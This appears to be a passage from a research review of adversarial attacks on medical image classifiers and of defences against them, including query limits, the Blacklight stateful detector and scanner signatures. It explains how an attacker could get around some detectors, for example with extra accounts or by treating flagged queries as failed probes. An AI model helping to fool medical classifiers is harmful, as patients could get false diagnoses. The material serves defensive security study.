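Intensity windowing has a less predictable effect in CT scans. A CT scan records density as one of thousands of values. The software keeps only the range that matters for the tissue and turns everything below it black and everything above it white. This removes changes well outside the range but enlarges those inside it. For the brain, the range is commonly 80 density units. If the software spreads these over 255 grey steps, a change of one unit becomes about three steps. A narrow window could therefore help an attacker who altered the stored scan.

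Transformations have done poorly in tests on finished adversarial examples. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) cites an earlier study of three white-box attacks, in which JPEG compression restored the right label for at most 11% of digits and 40% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Blurring the whole image restored between 27% and 62%. Morimoto and colleagues add that transforming every input also distorts the unaltered ones and so lowers accuracy. The comparison did not include HopSkipJump, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that compression might restore more of them.

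That advantage lasts only if the attacker searches without the transformation. HopSkipJump sends images to the whole system and reads the resulting label, so if the system includes compression, the attack finds the decision boundary with compression applied. For this reason, the black-and-white filter in Chen and colleagues' random-forest test did not stop the attack, although a well-chosen threshold made the perturbations larger. Random cropping was also ineffective against PopSkipJump.

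Transformations are more useful against an attacker who uses one system to find an adversarial photograph and then submits it to another, as the dermatologist with the clinic's copy of the model does. The second system may resize or compress photographs differently.

### Letting the model answer "unknown"

The "unknown" class that Chen and colleagues suggested means the attacker has to change the model's output further. For example, the mole with a score of 0.8 for "malignant" has a raw output z of 1.39. Without the new class, z has to fall to 0 for the model to answer "benign". If the model instead answers "benign" only when the score is below 0.2, z has to fall to −1.39. The perturbation then has to be twice as large, provided z falls steadily as the perturbation grows.

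A study of X-ray classifiers gives an idea of the downside of these defences, although its aim was to detect attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) sorted 624 chest X-rays of children by a pneumonia model's confidence score for the correct class. The score was above 0.8 for 429 X-rays and between 0.5 and 0.8 for 128. The model misclassified the remaining 67.

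If that model returned "unknown" whenever neither class scored above 0.8, it would refer those 128 X-rays, and perhaps some of the 67, to a radiologist. The radiologist would then read between 21% and 31% of the X-rays, most of which the model would have labelled correctly. The exact share is uncertain because the counts imply an accuracy of 89%, while the paper elsewhere gives 94%. This would add little work at a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. It would add much more at a screening programme that bought the software because it had too few radiologists, and patients there would wait longer for an answer.

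The new class also makes it easier for an attacker to delay a diagnosis or create work for the clinic, because moving an image into the "unknown" band takes a smaller change than moving it across to the other label.

### Pushing the image back across the boundary

HopSkipJump's adversarial examples lie only just past the decision boundary, so a defender can also try to push them back. Morimoto and colleagues use this to correct labels. Their method moves a suspected adversarial example in the direction that most reduces the model's confidence in its current label. When the label changes, the method takes the new one as its guess at the original. This takes a few gradient steps instead of thousands of queries because the defender has full access to the model.

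The defence was tested on 1,000 successful adversarial examples per attack from each of three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Against untargeted HopSkipJump, it restored between 99.1% and 100% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.468, while the smallest average correction was only 0.0001.

The correction can restore the correct label without undoing the perturbation. On ImageNet, it did so while moving almost at a right angle to the direction back to the original image, with a cosine of about 0.01 or less. HopSkipJump had performed badly there, with an average distance of 23 between the adversarial and original images, so even a poor adversarial example can be easy to correct if it lies next to the correct class.

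Targeted attacks are harder to correct because a third class may be closer to the altered image than the original class is. When HopSkipJump targeted one of the classes that the model ranked second to fifth, the defence restored only 52% to 82% of labels on ImageNet, and it did worse for lower-ranked targets. If an attack turned a grade of 3 into a 0 on a retinal model that grades from 0 to 4, the defence might change the 0 to a 1 instead of restoring the 3.

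With two classes, correction is trivial. If an image labelled "benign" changes label, the new label can only be "malignant", whether or not anyone altered the image. The method therefore only reverses the model's answer, and its success depends entirely on knowing which answers to reverse.

Morimoto and colleagues rely on a separate detector to identify adversarial examples, and warn that their method turns an unaltered image into an adversarial example if the detector flags it by mistake. The detector they used attacks each input and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. It correctly passed between 83% and 96% of unaltered images, depending on its settings and the image collection, and the model's accuracy on unaltered images fell to the same level. They did not test the detector on adversarial examples made by HopSkipJump.

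### Detecting an image that changes too easily

Adding random noise can also reveal that an image is near the decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a method from language models that makes 25 noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. At the best noise level for each dataset, it restored the correct label to 99.9% of the digits, 72% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 82% of the ImageNet photographs that HopSkipJump had altered. At the highest noise level they tried, the CIFAR-10 figure was only 14%, so the level has to suit the data.

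If the boundary were flat, a random change would restore the correct label only about half the time. The higher rates suggest that many adversarial examples lie in a small bulge of the wrong class, surrounded on most sides by the correct class. Morimoto and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use noise to detect attacks on medical images. Their method compares the model's score before and after adding Gaussian noise and flags the image if the score changes too much. It repeats the noise eight times and uses the median. The usual threshold is twice the standard deviation of the shifts on unaltered images.

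The tests covered chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three models for each. They did not include HopSkipJump, and all four attacks tested had full access to the model. The results are still relevant because the attacks stopped once the label changed, so they should have ended near the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does. DeepFool is the closest comparison, since it looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

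| Attack | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| BIM | 95.1% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 2.5% |

These averages exclude failed attacks and images that the model had misclassified before the attack. A separate test on all 624 X-rays included both, and the method flagged 86.1% of the attacked images.

Attacks are presumably rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most flagged scans would be unaltered. If ten scans in 10,000 were adversarial, the detector would flag about nine of them along with about 300 unaltered ones. Many of the false alarms would probably be borderline scans, since noise moves the score most when the model is unsure. It is reasonable to send flagged scans to a radiologist, but reversing their labels automatically would be dangerous.

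Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also claim that nobody could craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they tried none. An attacker could move the image further past the boundary. If the boundary were flat, noise of 0.03 per value would move an image towards or away from it by about 0.03, so an image 0.06 beyond it would keep its wrong label in about 98% of noisy copies. Adding 0.06 to HopSkipJump's median distance of 0.84 on ImageNet makes the perturbation only about 7% larger. The boundary's bulges make this estimate too favourable to the attacker, and the score might still change enough to raise the alarm. But an attacker who can see the alarm can treat a flagged image as a failed query and use HopSkipJump to search for the nearest image that gets the wrong label without setting off the alarm.

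## Defences that limit queries or verify the image

To run HopSkipJump, an attacker needs the model's answers for thousands of slightly different versions of one image and must then submit an altered file. A service can obstruct this search without changing its model by limiting how many queries it answers or rejecting runs of near-identical images. It can also reject any file that has changed since the scanner made it.

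### Limiting the number of queries

A limit of 1,800 requests a minute, which Google's image service had in 2019, would hardly slow an attacker down, but a limit of 50 a day would. The table shows how long different numbers of queries take under each limit.

| Queries | Source of the number | 1,800 a minute | 50 a day | 50 a day on each of ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | Average for the RayS-based attack on breast ultrasound | 10 seconds | 7 days | Under a day |
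| 2,500 | Ten rounds of HopSkipJump on a 224-by-224 image | 1.4 minutes | 50 days | 5 days |
| 15,000 | Largest budget in the heart-recording tests | 8 minutes | 300 days | 30 days |
| 25,000 | Budget in the 2019 HopSkipJump tests | 14 minutes | 500 days | 50 days |

Extra accounts shorten the attack in proportion, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company controls who can open an account. A company that signs a contract with each clinic has more control over this than one that offers a free phone app. The limit is also less effective against newer attacks that need fewer queries. DPAttack needed a median of 21 queries against Google's service, less than half of one day's allowance.

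Charging for queries does little to deter attacks. According to Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 queries. At that price, 25,000 queries would have cost $37.50, which someone committing insurance fraud could easily afford.

A strict limit on queries suits individual users better than hospitals. Someone who checks moles with a phone app might send a few photographs a month and never notice a limit of 50 a day. A hospital might send 500 scans a day. If the vendor set the limit at 1,000 to allow for busy days, someone at the hospital could use the spare 500 a day to run ten rounds of HopSkipJump in five days. A limit per patient, which the heart-recording study proposed, would suit hospitals better because few patients have more than a handful of scans a day, but the service would have to trust the patient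 ID numbers that the hospital supplies.

None of these limits works if the software runs on the clinic's own computer and the vendor never sees the queries. The vendor could build a limit into the product, but a determined owner might be able to remove it.

### Recognising near-identical queries

In the HopSkipJump paper, Chen and colleagues noted that a service might treat many similar queries within a short time as fraud. Stateful detection works this way. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes its usual parts, which handle each query as follows:

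1. The system reduces the new image to a short description, or fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
3. If the new fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one, it flags the query and either refuses to answer or closes the account.

HopSkipJump's queries are easy to spot because most of them are tiny variations on a few images at the model's decision boundary. Camera noise alone would normally make two photographs of the same mole, taken a second apart, differ far more than two queries from the same batch of variations.

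Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It keeps a separate history of queries for each account. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy. The detector flags a new query if the average distance between its numbers and those of the 50 most similar queries in the history is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs if they arrived in random order. After each alarm, the service closes the account and clears its history.

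The detector was tested against Boundary Attack, not HopSkipJump. A successful targeted attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, so the attacker would have needed nearly 300 accounts for one image. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries, or about 288 over the whole attack. It therefore caught the attack about as often as it could. If it recognised HopSkipJump as reliably, ten rounds would use up about 49 accounts. That would be a serious obstacle if each account required a contract or a valid credit card, but a minor one if it required only an email address.

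### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that the attacker has as many accounts as they want. Their system compares each query with recent queries from every account and refuses to answer the ones it flags. It has to be fast, because comparing one 224-by-224 image with a million others pixel by pixel took the researchers 23 minutes. Blacklight instead compares fingerprints, which it makes in four steps:

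1. Round every value in the image to the nearest of a few widely spaced levels, 50 brightness steps apart. This erases most small changes.
2. Write the values in one long row and divide it into overlapping windows of 20 or 50 values, each starting one value after the last.
3. Turn each window into a code with a hash function. The code changes completely if any value in the window changes, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the values. A secret random number, added before hashing, stops an attacker from computing the codes in advance.
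4. Keep the 50 codes that come highest in numerical order.

Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 codes match those of an earlier query. The table gives the results against targeted HopSkipJump.

| Images | Attack queries flagged | Average queries until detection | Median queries to finish without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.3% | 6 | 7,948 |
| Traffic signs | 98.3% | 6 | 3,968 |
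| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.4% | 6 | 957 |
| ImageNet photographs | 98.3% | 7 | 12,625 |

Blacklight detected all of the attacks, 50 on ImageNet and 100 on each of the other collections. When it refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

Blacklight detected HopSkipJump after six or seven queries, before the attack had sent any probes. A rough calculation shows why. The attack opens with a binary search that blends two images, and the change from one blend to the next halves each time. If the two images differ by 80 brightness steps at a typical value, the seventh blend differs from the sixth by 80/128, or about 0.6 of a step. This moves only about one value in 80 to a different rounding level, so about half of the 50-value windows stay the same, which is roughly the proportion at which Blacklight raises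 the alarm.

Li, Shan and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump against the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, but had the service refuse flagged queries instead of closing accounts. The detector raised its first alarm after 52 queries on average and flagged only 1.7% of the queries, so every attack succeeded. The detector was designed for services that close flagged accounts, and this result shows how much it depends on accounts being hard to replace.

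Blacklight was tested against simulated versions of HopSkipJump that used very few queries, to see how well it would detect more efficient attacks. It detected all of the 50-query attacks and 91% of the 10-query attacks. These results are encouraging, but DPAttack came out years later and changes whole runs of values at once, so Blacklight may do worse against it.

### Telling attacks from harmless repetition

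People sometimes send similar images for innocent reasons. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight and a new detector on sequences of 50 images. The attack sequences came from five attacks, including HopSkipJump. The table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind the detectors flagged in the ImageNet test.

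| Sequence | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, retuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with different random noise each time | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed most of the attacks. The 18 alarms on unrelated photographs are also more than expected. If Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, at most about 5 of 100 such sequences should have contained a false alarm.

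The new detector first groups similar queries as Blacklight does, but with some randomness in the rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether each of the model's scores is related to those before it. An attacker chooses queries using earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern over time, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the scores for harmless stills to vary independently. The service can run this test even if it shows users only labels.

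In another test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries from each of 20 HopSkipJump attacks among 7,000 harmless images. They report a true positive rate of 1.00 for the new detector on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false positive rates of 0.00 and 0.04. Blacklight's false positive rates were 0.21 and 0.37. These can't be compared with the 0.1% in the Blacklight paper, because Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. They define the true positive rate as the share that belonged to an attack. By those definitions, the two rates should add up to 1, but the new detector's ImageNet rates add up to 1.04, so at least one definition must be wrong.

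Across all the attacks, the new detector identified an attack after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough to interrupt HopSkipJump, but an attack that needs only 21 queries might finish before being detected.

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine how a series of queries fits together by linking each new query to the most similar earlier one. HopSkipJump's queries form a tree in which each cluster of probes around a boundary point links to the next cluster. Ordinary queries link more or less at random. The system screens out most harmless queries by their similarity scores and uses a neural network to judge the shape formed by the rest. Its false-alarm rate was 0.04%.

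Adaptive attacks have defeated several stateful detectors. They succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar system, but only 4.08% against Query Provenance Analysis. The last figure comes from that system's own developers, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Stateful detection in a hospital

The camera stills suggest what might go wrong with medical images, though what follows is reasoning rather than test results. An ultrasound clip is a series of nearly identical frames, so Blacklight's usual settings would probably flag many of them. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan also look alike, but each has its own noise, which might change enough codes to prevent a match. Many scans also have large black borders. Li, Shan and colleagues had to use longer windows for handwritten digits because of the digits' black backgrounds, and scans might need a similar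 adjustment.

If a hospital resends exactly the same file because its connection failed, the service can easily allow the repeat by returning its first answer. An attacker learns nothing new from this, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same file.

Stateful detection would be harder to use with heart recordings. A classifier that labels single heartbeats might receive about 100,000 a day from one patient, most of them nearly identical, so a detector that flagged similar queries would be useless. By the flat-boundary calculation, HopSkipJump also needs among the fewest queries for short recordings, so stateful detection would be least practical where the attack is easiest. A system that tracked patterns over time might do better, but a patient's heart rhythm also changes over time.

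The response to an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a hospital that sends 500 scans a day would have a false alarm about every two days. If the service closed the account after an alarm, the hospital would soon lose access. If the service only withheld its answer, a radiologist would have to read that one scan without the model's help, which seems acceptable.

Stateful detection also requires the service to keep some record of patients' images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Blacklight's fingerprints, which take up about 2 gigabytes per million, reduce this risk because they contain only codes. But a fingerprint stored with an account name and a time still records that someone had a scan, so a hospital might have to treat it as patient data. To detect an attack spread over several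 clinics, the vendor would also have to pool their fingerprints, and the clinics might not agree to that.

Deleting Blacklight's query records sooner protects patients' privacy but helps an attacker who is willing to wait. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that if Blacklight cleared its records once a day, HopSkipJump could still succeed on a CIFAR-10 photograph after about three years. The same calculation gives about a month and a half if Blacklight cleared them every hour.

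Stateful detection can't identify attacks that don't query the model, such as transfer attacks. To defend against these, Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined their detector with a form of adversarial training that uses examples made on several other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of the strongest transfer attack they tried from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the model's error rate on ordinary photographs from 7.8% to 14.6%.

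They also mention that an attacker may not care which image the model gets wrong, which leaves another gap in the defence. If a model is 92% accurate, someone who tries unrelated images should find a mistake after about 13. A dermatologist with hundreds of benign moles to choose from could send the insurer the photographs that the classifier already labels malignant. The insurer would have no run of similar queries or altered image to detect.

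### Five medical defences and an informed attacker

Some researchers have built defences specifically for medical images. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five of them against an attacker who knows about the defence and plans for it. The table gives the defended models' accuracy (%) without an attack, under the attack the defence's developers used, and under the new attack.

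| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Adversarial training with a similar detector for each class | Chest X-rays | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| The same | Retinal scans | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT images | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
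| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |

The average of several networks was almost as accurate under the original attack as without one, but the informed attacker fooled it every time, which shows that the original kind of test can be very misleading. Under the original attack on X-rays, the extra layers did no better than an undefended model, which was right 62.3% of the time. They also failed to protect a model that outlines abnormal areas in brain scans. The informed attack lowered its score from 82.9 to 18.5, where 100 is a perfect match with the correct outline.

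Levy and colleagues rebuilt the defences, in two cases substituting a standard network because the original design performed poorly on their data. They did not test HopSkipJump. All their attacks used gradients, which came from substitute models for the noise-removal defence and from the defended model for the others.

They conclude that the defences provide no security at all, which goes further than their results. An attacker who sees only labels has less information, and some of these defences might hinder such an attacker. But they also point out that an attacker could buy a medical product and extract the model from it, so a hospital shouldn't assume that attackers will see only labels. A serious test of a defence has to include attacks designed with that defence in mind.

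Levy and colleagues recommend securing the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and delivers the scans, instead of adding more detectors. An intruder can reach it through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or equipment in the building. More than 500 health care organisations reported data breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to encrypt traffic on the network and keep its software up to date.

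This is good advice for any hospital, whether or not it uses AI. Following it would keep out most strangers, but not the drug company or the dermatologist, who already have the files.

### Signing the image at the scanner

The second recommendation is a digital signature, which lets the receiver check that a file hasn't changed since the scanner made it.

1. The scanner runs the finished file through a hash function, which produces a short code.
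2. It encrypts the code with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature, which the scanner attaches to the file.
3. Before the classifier reads the file, the receiving computer hashes it again. It also decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key and compares the two codes.

Changing even one pixel by one brightness step makes the image's code differ from the signed one, so the check detects an invisible perturbation as reliably as a large one, whichever attack produced it. The attacker can't sign the altered file without the private key. Unlike adversarial training or added noise, a signature doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

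If the service refuses every file without a valid signature, it also blocks HopSkipJump's search, because the blends and probes are all altered images and would get no labels. An attacker could run the search on an unprotected copy of the model, but the protected service would still reject the finished image. Signatures would therefore stop a drug company from altering its trial scans after capture, provided the regulator checked them and the company couldn't get at the scanner's key.

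Levy and colleagues say that the DICOM format already has a place for signatures and that some scanners can create them. The receiving system would have to reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature. A hospital whose older scanners can't create signatures would then be unable to use the classifier for some of its patients. Ordinary processing, such as compressing a scan or removing the patient's name, also changes the file, so a signature on the whole file would no longer match. The software that made the change would have to check the old signature and add its own, and the hospital would have to protect that software's signing key as well.

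A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since signing. If someone tampers with the scanner's software, the scanner may sign an image that is already false. If a dermatologist photographs another patient's melanoma with a camera that signs its files, the signature will be valid because the photograph is genuine, even though the claim is false. The signature would also be valid if there were a sticker on the lens.

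Photographs from a patient's own phone are even harder to verify. The hospital has no key for the phone and doesn't control its software, so it can't tell whether the patient edited the picture before sending it. A skin-checking app could sign each photograph as the patient takes it, but the patient might be able to alter the app or photograph an edited picture on a screen. A limit on queries would be more practical for such an app.
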